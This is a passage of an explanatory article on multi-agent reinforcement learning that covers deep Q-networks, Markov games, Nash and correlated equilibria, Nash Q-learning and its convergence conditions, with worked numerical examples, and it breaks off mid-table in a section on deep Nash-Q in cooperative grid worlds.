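# Deep Q-networks combined with Nash equilibrium computation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

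## Why several learners at once are hard to train

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on the others' actions as well as its own. Examples include warehouse robots, bidders in a market and opponents in a board game.

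One way to train several agents at once is to combine deep Q-networks with Nash equilibrium computation. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates how good each action is. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the combined method, a network estimates the value of every combination of the agents' actions, and a separate routine searches those estimates for an equilibrium.

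Combining deep Q-networks with Nash equilibrium computation is meant to address two difficulties that Adams, Padmanabhan and Shekhar (2020) name in *Resolving Implicit Coordination in Multi-Agent Deep RL with Deep Q-Networks*, non-stationarity and the exponential growth of the space of states and actions. Both are hard to understand without some idea of how a single agent learns.

### One agent learning alone

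The usual model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state s of the environment and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

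The agent's objective is the discounted return, the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, as 9 one step later and as about 3.5 ten steps later. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, offer another reading: 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends at any given step.

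A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy, here the best one. Q-learning estimates these values without knowing T. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The training target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards this target. Suppose the entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 6 above the entry, so the entry rises by 0.1 × 6 to 4.6.

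The table converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the usual condition on α, that its sum over time must be infinite and the sum of its squares finite. The guarantee holds only if the transition probabilities and rewards also stay the same throughout learning.

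Tables become useless when there are millions of states, because the agent will never visit most of them. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and a target. Naive training is unstable because the network being trained also supplies the target, so every update shifts the target. Consecutive experiences are also similar, and a network that trains on them in order can specialise on the latest few and lose what it learned earlier.

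DQN has a technique for each problem. A target network, a copy of the main network that is updated only periodically, estimates the value of the next state. A replay buffer stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), from which training draws random batches. Once the buffer is full, new transitions replace the oldest. Albrecht and colleagues tested both techniques on an 8 × 8 grid with one agent fetching one item. With only a target network, the agent did no better than with neither technique. With only a replay buffer, it improved slightly and erratically. With both, it learned quickly and came close to the best possible return.

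### Markov games and their equilibria

Lloyd Shapley extended this kind of model to several decision-makers in 1953. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all the agents observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action a = (a₁, a₂, …). A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with only one state is a single game that the agents play repeatedly.

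What a learning method can achieve depends heavily on how the agents' rewards are related. In a two-agent zero-sum game, the rewards sum to zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so they differ only in what they know and do. A general-sum game places no restriction on rewards. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation (−1 each) to mutual defection (−3 each).

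From here on, the example is a small common-payoff game in which two agents each choose a side. Each earns 10 if the sides match and nothing otherwise.

| Agent's reward | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 10 | 0 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 10 |

An agent's best response is a strategy that earns it the most when the other agents' strategies are fixed. If the partner goes left, the best response is Left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. This game has three. In the first both agents go left, in the second both go right, and in either case each earns 10. In the third, each agent picks a side by tossing a fair coin. Against a coin-tossing partner, Left and Right both earn 5 on average, so neither agent can earn more by changing its strategy alone.

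Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose all three moves with equal probability. An equilibrium may be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only one is mutual defection. A game may also have several equilibria. This hardly matters in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria give a player the same expected return. But in the left-right game, both agents earn nothing if one acts on the left equilibrium and the other on the right one. Game theorists call the problem of choosing among equilibria "equilibrium selection".

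### The moving target

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each its own Q-learner or DQN and let it treat the others as part of the environment. Such an agent, called an independent learner, estimates Q(s, aᵢ), the value of its own action aᵢ in state s, without observing the others' actions.

From where it stands, the chance of reaching state s′ is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

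where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, π₋ᵢ for the probability that they choose them, and the sum runs over all the combinations they might choose. T is a property of the environment and does not change. But π₋ᵢ changes whenever the others learn something, and Tᵢ changes with it. The same goes for the rewards. This is non-stationarity, and it breaks the assumption on which the convergence of Q-learning rests.

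Suppose that in the left-right game the partner goes left with probability 0.8. Left is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the agent and Right is worth 2, so an independent learner will rightly come to prefer Left. But the partner is also learning, and its probability of going left later falls to 0.3. Left is now worth 3 and Right is worth 7, so the average reward of an agent that always goes left would fall from 8 to 3. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the game stay the same.

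A replay buffer makes this worse because it still holds experience from before the drift. Suppose that the agent tried both sides equally often throughout, and that half the buffer dates from the earlier period. The stored rewards then average 5.5 for Left and 4.5 for Right, so a network that trains on them still favours Left, the wrong side. Left keeps the higher average until the old experience makes up less than 40 per cent of the buffer. Albrecht and colleagues describe the same problem in chess, where a player keeps training on stored games in which a weak opening worked, long after the opponent has learned to refute it. A shorter buffer, or one that corrects for the age of its contents, reduces the problem. With a single agent, by contrast, the buffer is one of the features that made DQN stable. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026)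 treats both the buffer and the periodic refresh of the target network as sources of non-stationarity that a table-based learner does not have.

The agent's own response also changes what its partner should do. Suppose one agent mostly goes left and the other mostly goes right. Each finds that the other side gives a higher reward, so both switch and miss each other again. Maisonhaute and colleagues use the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but the best reply changes as the opponent's policy changes. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, warns that agents can enter an endless cycle of adapting to each other.

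*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), notes that independent learners may fail to converge in theory but often perform acceptably in practice. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with a single central learner that chose actions for both agents. They used an 11 × 11 grid where two agents collect two items, one of which takes both agents to lift. Both methods learned the best possible plan, which takes 13 steps. The independent learners improved faster because each had only 6 actions to explore in each state, while the central learner had 36 pairs of actions. Non-stationarity therefore removes the guarantee of convergence, but only sometimes worsens performance. Researchers proposing a more elaborate method have to show that it beats independent learning on the task in question.

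### What joint-action values repair

The obvious fix is to include the others' actions in the value function. Instead of Q(s, aᵢ), each agent can learn Qᵢ(s, a), the value to it of a joint action. In the left-right game, the agent learns four values instead of two: 10 for matching on the left, 10 for matching on the right, and 0 for each mismatch. These values are the same whether the partner goes left with probability 0.8 or 0.3. Every reward in the replay buffer remains correct, however old, because each stored transition now includes all the actions that determined the reward. An agent that knows the four values and has a fresh estimate of how often the partner goes left can also immediately calculate the value of Left, which is 8 when that probability is 0.8 and 3 when it is 0.3.

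That takes care of one source of non-stationarity. Given the state and the joint action, the reward and the transition no longer depend on anything hidden. The other source is the value of what comes afterwards, and it remains. If the agents follow the joint policy π from the next state on, the value of a joint action is

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

with the outer sum over next states and the inner one over the joint actions a′ that the agents might take there. The others' policies are still in the formula, inside π.

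Adding one step before the left-right game shows how much this can matter. In this opening state, the agents take a joint action that pays nothing and always leads to the left-right choice, with γ = 0.9. If the partner will go left with probability 0.8 and the agent responds as well as it can, the next state is worth 8 and the opening state is worth 7.2. If the partner's probability of going left is 0.3, the agent's best reply is Right, and the opening state is worth 6.3. It is worth 9 if both agents will reliably match, and 4.5 if each will choose independently at random with equal probability. Even if the agent knows every reward and transition exactly, it may not know which of these values to train towards.

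An agent learning alone picks the action with the highest Q-value, but when Q-values are assigned to joint actions, one agent cannot choose the highest-valued joint action on its own. In a common-payoff game, a central controller can treat the joint action as a single action and take the maximum. When rewards differ, there is no single number to maximise. The controller could add the agents' rewards together, but Albrecht and colleagues point out that there may be no way of merging rewards into one that leads to equilibrium policies. Joint-action values therefore need to be paired with a rule that predicts what all the agents will do in a given state.

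### The price in joint actions

Learning about joint actions also means learning many more values. If each of N agents has k actions, there are k^N joint actions. Each agent has its own payoff for each joint action, so a full description of the game at one state takes N × k^N numbers.

| Agents, with 5 actions each | Joint actions | Payoffs at one state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 125 | 375 |
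| 5 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 97,656,250 |

Two agents with five moves each, the case Adams and colleagues study, have only 25 joint actions in each state, which is easy to handle. Ten such agents have almost ten million. The number grows this quickly only when each new agent adds its own actions. If engineers divide a fixed set of power plant controls among more agents, the number of joint settings stays the same.

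The number of states can also grow very quickly. Discussions of scale often confuse this with the previous problem, but the two need different remedies. On the 11 × 11 grid above, Albrecht and colleagues count 42,602 states, few enough to store in a table. On a 15 × 15 grid with random starting positions and skill levels, two agents and two items give about five billion states, and three of each give about 360 trillion. Neural networks handle this surprisingly well because they give similar states similar values, so they can apply what they learn in one state to others like it. On the five-billion-state version, Albrecht and colleagues trained independent agents with an actor-critic method, which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them. After about three hours of training on an ordinary desktop processor, the agents had learned to collect nearly all the items. With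 three agents and three items, agents trained by the same method still learned to collect some of them.

A standard DQN scales poorly to joint actions because it has one output per action. Ten agents with five actions each would need a final layer of 9,765,625 outputs, and each training example corrects only the output for the joint action the agents took. Feeding the joint action in as an input instead lets the network generalise across similar joint actions. But a solver that needs the whole payoff table must then query the network 9,765,625 times for one state.

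### The proposal

Combining DQN with equilibrium computation has this drawback, but it gives a definite prediction of what the other learners will do. Albrecht and colleagues call the general scheme joint-action learning with game theory, and describe it using tables instead of networks.

1. Estimate joint-action values. For each agent i, a network learns Qᵢ(s, a) for every joint action a.
2. Read the estimates as a game. At any one state s, the values Q₁(s, ·), Q₂(s, ·) and so on become the payoffs of a one-shot game, the stage game.
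3. Solve it. An equilibrium solver takes these payoffs and returns an equilibrium, which gives each agent a probability for each of its actions.
4. Use the solution twice. In the current state, each agent acts on its own part of the equilibrium, apart from occasional random exploration. In the next state, the equilibrium supplies the value that goes into the training target.

The target for agent i becomes

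rᵢ + γ Valueᵢ(s′)

where Valueᵢ(s′) is the payoff that agent i expects if everyone plays the equilibrium of the stage game at s′. Compared with ordinary Q-learning, the only change is that an equilibrium value stands where the maximum used to be. The payoffs look one-shot, but they carry the future with them, since each Q-value already includes the discounted rewards expected later on.

In the two-step example, the solver returns (Left, Left) with a value of 10 for the left-right game, so the target for the opening is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Because this calculation doesn't use the partner's current behavior, the partner's drift from 0.8 to 0.3 no longer shifts the target. The target still shifts as the networks' estimates improve, as it does in single-agent DQN.

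The method assumes that every agent will play the equilibrium the solver returned. Suppose that in this equilibrium both agents go left, which is worth 10, while a mismatch is worth 0. If the partner is another kind of learner that goes left with probability 0.3, the agent still trains towards a next-state value of 10, but earns only 3 on average when it goes left. An agent that builds the stage game for itself also has to observe everyone's actions and rewards and keep estimates for all of them. Each transition in a training batch has its own next state, so a single update on a batch of 128 requires solving 128 stage games, and computing an equilibrium is hard in general.

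Even when all the agents follow the scheme, they have to choose the same equilibrium. Implicit coordination would let them do this without communicating, if each applied the same rule to the same information. But separately trained networks give slightly different estimates. One agent might value both going left at 10.1 and both going right at 9.9, while the other estimates the reverse. If they then follow a sensible rule such as "take the equilibrium with the highest total payoff", one goes left and the other goes right, and both earn nothing.

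## Nash Q-learning with tables

Q-learning used equilibrium values well before it used deep networks. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) developed the method for agents that store their estimates in tables. Tables avoid one of the difficulties above, in which small differences between networks send agents to different equilibria. Agents that start from the same table values, watch the same transitions and apply the same updates will hold identical estimates. When a stage game has several equilibria, they still have to settle which one to use, and that choice affects both what they learn and how they act.

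### Minimax-Q, the zero-sum forerunner

Nash Q-learning generalises an algorithm for games in which the choice of equilibrium hardly matters. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered two agents with directly opposed goals. The resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a minimax value:

V₁(s) = max over P of [ min over a₂ of Σ P(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ]

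Here P is a probability distribution over agent 1's own actions, and the sum runs over those actions. The agent assumes its opponent will choose the most damaging reply to each distribution, and it picks the distribution with the highest worst-case average. If agent 1's Q-values at some state are 3 when both agents play their first action, 1 when both play their second, and −1 otherwise, then playing its first action with probability 1/3 gives agent 1 an average of 1/3 whatever the opponent does. Any other distribution gives the opponent a reply that pushes the average lower, so the state is worth 1/3. For larger games, a linear program (a standard and fast kind of optimisation) finds the best distribution.

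Minimax-Q converges to the true values under the same conditions as single-agent Q-learning, except that the agents must keep trying every joint action. The proof came two years after the algorithm. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman credits Csaba Szepesvári with helping to state the convergence conditions that minimax-Q turned out to satisfy. Shapley had shown in 1953 that the corresponding calculation converges when the rewards and transition probabilities are known.

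Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified game of soccer, which Albrecht and colleagues describe in detail. Two players move around a grid of 4 by 5 cells, and a player who carries the ball into the other's cell loses it. A goal earns +1 for the scorer and −1 for the opponent, and every step has a 10 per cent chance of ending the match in a draw. Littman trained minimax-Q and independent Q-learning for a million steps each. He then froze one policy from each and played it for 100,000 steps against three opponents, which were a random player, a player that followed hand-written rules, and a Q-learner trained to beat the frozen policy.

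| Opponent | Matches won by minimax-Q | Matches won by independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 53.7% | 76.3% |
| Trained to beat the policy | 37.5% | 0% |

Independent Q-learning did much better against the hand-written rules because its policy happened to exploit their weaknesses. But that policy was deterministic, so an opponent with time to study it could always anticipate its moves. Minimax-Q gave up some wins against a weak opponent in exchange for protection against a strong one. It still won fewer than half its matches against the third opponent, where an exact minimax policy would have won half, so training had probably not finished.

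### The algorithm

Outside zero-sum games, it makes little sense to assume that the other agent will do as much damage as possible. Hu and Wellman's agents assume that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium. Each agent follows the four-step scheme above with tables in place of networks, one for its own joint-action values and one for every other agent's, all of which it can start at zero. After each move, it computes an equilibrium (π₁, …, πₙ) of the stage game at the next state s′ and then updates one entry in each table:

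Qⱼ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, a) + α [ rⱼ + γ NashQⱼ(s′) ]

The term NashQⱼ(s′) is agent j's average payoff when everyone plays the equilibrium:

NashQⱼ(s′) = Σ π₁(a₁′) · … · πₙ(aₙ′) · Qⱼ(s′, a′)

with the sum over all joint actions a′. Having to see the other agents' rewards is a strong requirement. A bidder at an auction, for instance, rarely learns what a rival's purchase was worth to the rival.

With two agents, the usual equilibrium solver is the Lemke-Howson algorithm (1964). It relies on the fact that two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when every action of either agent is unused or a best response to the other agent's strategy. The algorithm starts at an artificial point where neither agent plays anything, so every action meets this condition by being unused. It exempts one action from the condition and increases that action's weight until some action of the other agent becomes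 a best response. That second action is now both unused and a best response, so the algorithm can increase its weight without violating the condition. The algorithm repeats this step with each action that becomes both unused and a best response, alternating between the agents, until the exempted action meets the condition again. It always reaches an equilibrium, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of actions. It returns a single equilibrium, and exempting a different action at the start may lead to a different one.

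The agents must run such a solver at every step of learning. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023) avoid this in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* with a variant in which a player sees neither the opponent's strategy nor its actions. They prove that their algorithm converges in two-player games with finitely many states and actions, and that the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the full-information game. Players can therefore find an equilibrium of such a game without the solver or the second table.

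### One update with three possible targets

Suppose that two agents arrive in a state where the tables hold these values. Both agents receive the same payoff.

| Payoff to each agent | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 2 |

Both agents playing A is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true of both playing B. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each agent plays A with probability 1/3. If agent 2 plays A with probability p, agent 1 earns 4p on average from A and 2(1 − p) from B. Both equal 4/3 when p = 1/3, so agent 1 cannot gain by changing its strategy alone, and the same holds for agent 2. The three equilibria are worth 4, 2 and 4/3 to each agent.

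In this example, the step into this state gave a reward of 0, the discount factor is 0.95, the learning rate is 0.1, and the entry to update is currently 3.

| Equilibrium the solver returns | Its value | Training target | Entry after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 4 | 3.8 | 3.08 |
| Both play B | 2 | 1.9 | 2.89 |
| Each plays A with probability 1/3 | 4/3 | 1.27 | 2.83 |

The selected equilibrium determines whether the entry goes up or down. In this game, Lemke-Howson returns (A, A) if it starts from either agent's action A, and (B, B) if it starts from either agent's action B. If two agents had identical tables but one started its solver from A and the other from B, their tables would differ after the update. The difference then carries into the stage games of earlier states, where it can also change the equilibria.

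### What the theorem requires

Hu and Wellman proved that the tables converge to the values of a Nash equilibrium of the whole Markov game, under restrictive conditions. Besides the requirements on exploration and the learning rate that minimax-Q also has, the stage games that arise during learning must meet one of two conditions:

- every one of them has a global optimum, a joint strategy that gives each agent the highest payoff it could get anywhere in the game; or
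- every one of them has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which an agent never loses, and typically gains, when another agent deviates.

The game above has a global optimum at (A, A). Common-payoff games always have a global optimum, and two-player zero-sum games always have a saddle point. The prisoner's dilemma has no global optimum because each agent does best by defecting while the other cooperates. But mutual defection is a saddle point, since an agent that switches to cooperation lowers its own payoff and raises the other's.

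Both conditions work because each agent's return is the same at every equilibrium of the required type. At a global optimum, each agent gets its maximum return. Saddle points also give equal returns, which can be shown by moving from one to another in two steps. First, agent 2 switches to its strategy from the second saddle point. Agent 1's return cannot fall, because deviations by others never hurt an agent at a saddle point. Agent 1 then switches too, and its return again cannot fall, because it is moving to a best response. The second saddle point is therefore at least as good for agent 1 as the first, and the same argument in reverse shows that they are equal.

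Albrecht and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires every agent to pick the global optimum, or the saddle point, whenever it computes a target. The game with payoffs 4 and 2 meets the first condition, but a solver that returns (B, B) produces a target of 1.9 instead of the required 3.8.

The conditions must hold for every stage game defined by the tables during learning. A designer can't easily check this in advance because the intermediate values depend on the order of the agents' experiences. In their critical survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) call it extremely unlikely that a game will meet the conditions, and add that natural examples are hard to find outside the zero-sum and common-payoff games that earlier algorithms could handle.

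### The flaw in the first proof

Hu and Wellman published a first version of the algorithm and a convergence proof in 1998. The proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two different sets of Q-values closer together. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap in the lemma's proof and gave a counterexample to the lemma.

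Two small games are enough to show how the lemma can fail. Think of them as two estimates of the same stage game.

| Joint action | Payoffs in the first estimate | Payoffs in the second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10, 10 | 11, 11 |
| A, B | 8, 11 | 9, 10 |
| B, A | 11, 8 | 10, 9 |
| B, B | 9, 9 | 8, 8 |

Every payoff differs by exactly 1 between the two estimates. In the first, B is better for each agent whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (B, B), worth 9. In the second, A is always better, so the only equilibrium is (A, A), worth 11. The equilibrium values therefore differ by 2. With a discount factor of 0.95, the training targets differ by 1.9, so the update can push the estimates apart. In zero-sum games, changing the payoffs by 1 changes the minimax value by at most 1.

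The problem arises in moving from the first estimate, whose equilibrium is a saddle point, to the second, whose equilibrium is a global optimum. Neither estimate looks problematic alone. Bowling proposed stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds, and examined how they narrow the class of games the result covers. The theorem therefore now requires the equilibria to be global optima throughout or saddle points throughout. Shoham and colleagues report that Bowling's paper, a 2001 paper by Littman and the journal version of Hu and Wellman's article together settled the dispute.

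### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman also tested whether learning works when the conditions fail. They used two games on a 3 × 3 grid, in which two agents start in the bottom corners and move one cell at a time. An agent earns 100 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. If both agents arrive at the same time, both earn 100. Agents that try to enter the same cell, other than a shared goal, bounce back and lose 1 each. The discount factor is 0.99.

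In the first game, each agent's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start, four moves away. The agents can take shortest paths that never collide, and each then gets 100 × 0.99³, or about 97. Several such pairs of paths exist, all with the same value, so the game has only one equilibrium Q-function (one complete set of equilibrium Q-values).

In the second game, both agents have the same goal, the middle cell of the top row, which is three moves away. Barriers above the two starting cells make a first move upwards fail half the time. Each agent would therefore prefer to start by moving sideways into the bottom middle cell, but they collide if both try. If agent 1 moves sideways and agent 2 moves up, agent 1 is sure to arrive in three moves, which is worth about 98. Agent 2 arrives at the same time only if it gets past the barrier, so its value is about 49. These values give the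 following stage game for the two useful opening moves.

| Payoffs to agents 1 and 2 | Agent 2 goes sideways | Agent 2 goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes sideways | 96, 48 | 98, 49 |
| Agent 1 goes up | 49, 98 | 73, 61 |

This game satisfies neither condition. It has no global optimum, because the agents reach their best payoffs of 98 in different cells. The equilibrium in which agent 1 goes sideways and agent 2 goes up is not a saddle point, because agent 1's payoff drops from 98 to 96 if agent 2 deviates. A second equilibrium Q-function is the mirror image of this one and favours agent 2. In a third, each agent goes sideways with probability 0.97, so they mostly collide and each can expect only about 49.

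Hu and Wellman found stage games that violated the conditions in both environments. Learning still converged consistently in the first game, so the conditions are not necessary for convergence, though they are sufficient. In the second game, learning sometimes failed to converge. A likely cause is the number of equilibrium Q-functions in that game. As long as the two agents' estimates are roughly equal, the opening stage game has all three equilibria, and the learning target will keep changing if the solver returns different equilibria on different visits. Two games are too few to confirm this, since they also differ in their barriers and in whether the agents share a goal.

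The paper also measured how well the agents performed after learning. Pairs using Nash Q-learning were more likely to end up on a jointly optimal path than pairs using single-agent Q-learning. Even when only one agent used Nash Q-learning, both agents did better than when neither used it. This is perhaps the most encouraging result in the paper, because the method assumes that everyone plays the computed equilibrium, which was false in those mixed pairs. An online version, which balanced exploration against using what the agents had already learned, improved performance further. But the experiments don't show how the method performs in larger environments. A 3 × 3 grid holds at most 72 arrangements of two agents in different cells, which gives 1,152 entries per table with four moves per agent.

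### Friend-or-Foe and correlated Q-learning

If the theorem covers only games with global optima or saddle points, an algorithm can look for those directly and skip the general equilibrium solver. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, recast Nash Q-learning in this way. The designer tells each agent whether the other is a friend or a foe. With a friend, the value of the next state is the highest Q-value of any joint action:

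V₁(s) = max over (a₁, a₂) of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

With a foe, the agent uses the minimax value from minimax-Q. The friend and foe values are both unique, so the agent doesn't have to choose among equilibria to compute the target, and it needs only its own Q-table. In the game with payoffs 4 and 2, the friend rule gives a value of 4 and a target of 3.8, while the foe rule gives a value of 4/3 and a target of 1.27.

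Friend-or-Foe Q-learning makes the target well defined, but the agents may still fail to coordinate when they act. In the left-right game, the friend rule correctly gives a value of 10, but an agent cannot use it to work out which of the two matching pairs its partner is aiming for. The rule does worse in the second grid game, where each agent gets its best outcome by going sideways while the other goes up. Two friend learners that always act on their highest values would both go sideways, bounce back and repeat this forever. The friend rule works well in common-payoff games with a single best joint action, and researchers later used it with neural networks.

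Correlated Q-learning, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed in 2003, changes the kind of equilibrium instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a known probability distribution and privately tells each agent its part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying. In symbols, for every agent i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

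Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

with the sum over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. These constraints are linear in π, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium quickly, even with more than two agents. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and some correlated equilibria pay everyone more than certain Nash equilibria do.

Albrecht and colleagues note that the selection problem is even more pronounced with correlated equilibria because there are more of them. Greenwald and Hall offered four selection rules. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the agents' values, the egalitarian rule maximises the lowest value, and the republican rule maximises the highest. Under the libertarian rule, each agent picks the equilibrium that is best for itself.

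Suppose that two robots meet at a narrow bridge.

| Payoffs to robots 1 and 2 | Robot 2 yields | Robot 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Robot 1 goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules select the same distribution here. Half the time, the mediator tells both robots to yield. A quarter of the time it tells only robot 1 to go, and in the remaining quarter only robot 2. Each robot gets 5.25 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. When a robot is told to yield, the other is yielding with probability 2/3, so the robot would earn about 4.67 on average whether it yields or goes. The republican rule selects the equilibrium with the highest individual payoff, but two equilibria tie at 7, so it needs another rule to choose between them. Under the libertarian rule, each robot selects the equilibrium in which it goes and the other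 yields, so both go and get 0.

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules do well here, but both compare one agent's payoffs with another's. This comparison is reasonable when one designer has set all the rewards on a common scale, and much harder to justify between firms with separate accounts. The agents also need the mediator, or at least a random signal that they all observe. Shoham and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect the signal behind a computed equilibrium to be available in a real situation. They also note that correlated Q-learning had no proof of convergence, although it reached uncorrelated Nash equilibria in experiments.

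### The case against equilibrium as a target

Shoham and colleagues think that these difficulties come from confusion about what the algorithms are for. An agent has reason to play a minimax strategy because it guarantees a minimum return against any opponent. But in their view, a Nash equilibrium strategy "has no prescriptive force". It is a best response only if the other agents play their parts of the equilibrium, and an agent cannot be sure they will. At most, an equilibrium identifies a point at which learning can stop. When there are several equilibria, the agents need what Shoham and colleagues call an oracle, an outside source that tells them all which one to play. It is then unclear why the agents need to learn to coordinate.

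Shoham and colleagues consider four problems that Nash Q-learning might be meant to solve. Researchers might want to describe how people learn, and would then test whether an algorithm matches human behaviour in the laboratory. A designer might want to control many agents that have to follow instructions. They argue that equilibrium is irrelevant in this case because the agents are not free to deviate. A theorist might ask which learning algorithms are in equilibrium with each other, treating the choice of algorithm as a move in a larger game. Or an engineer might want the best learner for an environment with certain kinds of other agents. Shoham and colleagues favour this last goal for artificial intelligence, and point to the Trading Agent Competition, in which teams entered programs to trade against each other. The programs computed no Nash equilibria, and most of them concentrated on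 simpler tasks such as predicting prices.

There is a reasonable defence when one designer trains all the agents. The "oracle" can then be a few lines of shared code, such as a fixed starting action for Lemke-Howson and a tie-breaking rule. The agents still have to learn the rewards and transitions, which the oracle does not supply. The review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) supports a version of this defence when it describes most such update rules as ways of computing an equilibrium, as opposed to learning that self-interested agents would naturally adopt. An equilibrium is also useful to a designer whose agents will later belong to different owners, since no owner will have a reason to reprogram one agent alone. But if the designer keeps control of all the agents and they share a reward, the objection holds, because maximising that reward is simpler and at least as good.

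The defence is weaker for an agent that has to deal with unfamiliar agents. Hu and Wellman's experiments with mixed pairs give some evidence that Nash Q-learning can help even then, but they tested it with only one kind of partner, in two small games. Shoham and colleagues accept that such comparisons are early steps towards the engineering question they favour, but complain that nobody had connected them to the convergence theory.

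The equilibrium of a single stage game matters in the much longer game partly because Q-values already include future rewards. If the values are exact and the agents play the corresponding stage-game equilibrium in every state, no agent can gain by deviating at one step or at many. Together, the stage equilibria then form an equilibrium of the whole Markov game, though only of the kind in which agents ignore the past.

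Nash Q-learning can miss better equilibria because its tables have no entry for what the other agent did last time. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma forever with a discount factor of 0.95. Each receives −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, and an agent that defects against a cooperator receives 0. The game has a single state, so Nash Q-learning adds the same future value to every payoff, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the stage game. The agents learn to defect forever, which gives each a return of −3 / (1 − 0.95) = −60. If each agent instead cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, both keep cooperating and each gets −1 / (1 − 0.95) = −20. An agent that defects first would get 0 once and then −3 at every later step, for a return of 0.95 × (−60) = −57, so neither has a reason to defect. These strategies are also a Nash equilibrium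 of the repeated game and give each agent 40 more than constant defection, but Nash Q-learning cannot find them.

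## Deep Q-networks with Nash action selection in cooperative grid worlds

When all agents receive the same reward, their interests don't conflict as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, and the best joint action is always an equilibrium. Adams and colleagues replaced the tables with deep Q-networks and trained two agents at a time on small grids, mostly with a shared reward for jobs such as delivering boxes. Nash-Q, their version of DQN with equilibrium computation, failed almost completely, while the independent learners it was supposed to improve on did well.

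The aim was to coordinate agents without a central controller, which needs a connection to every agent and stops them all if it fails. Each agent would instead apply fixed rules to Q-values to work out its own part of a joint action.

### Four methods and their training targets

The four methods differ mainly in the next-state value that goes into the training target. For agent 1, the targets are as follows.

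| Method | Training target for agent 1 | Networks |
|---|---|---|
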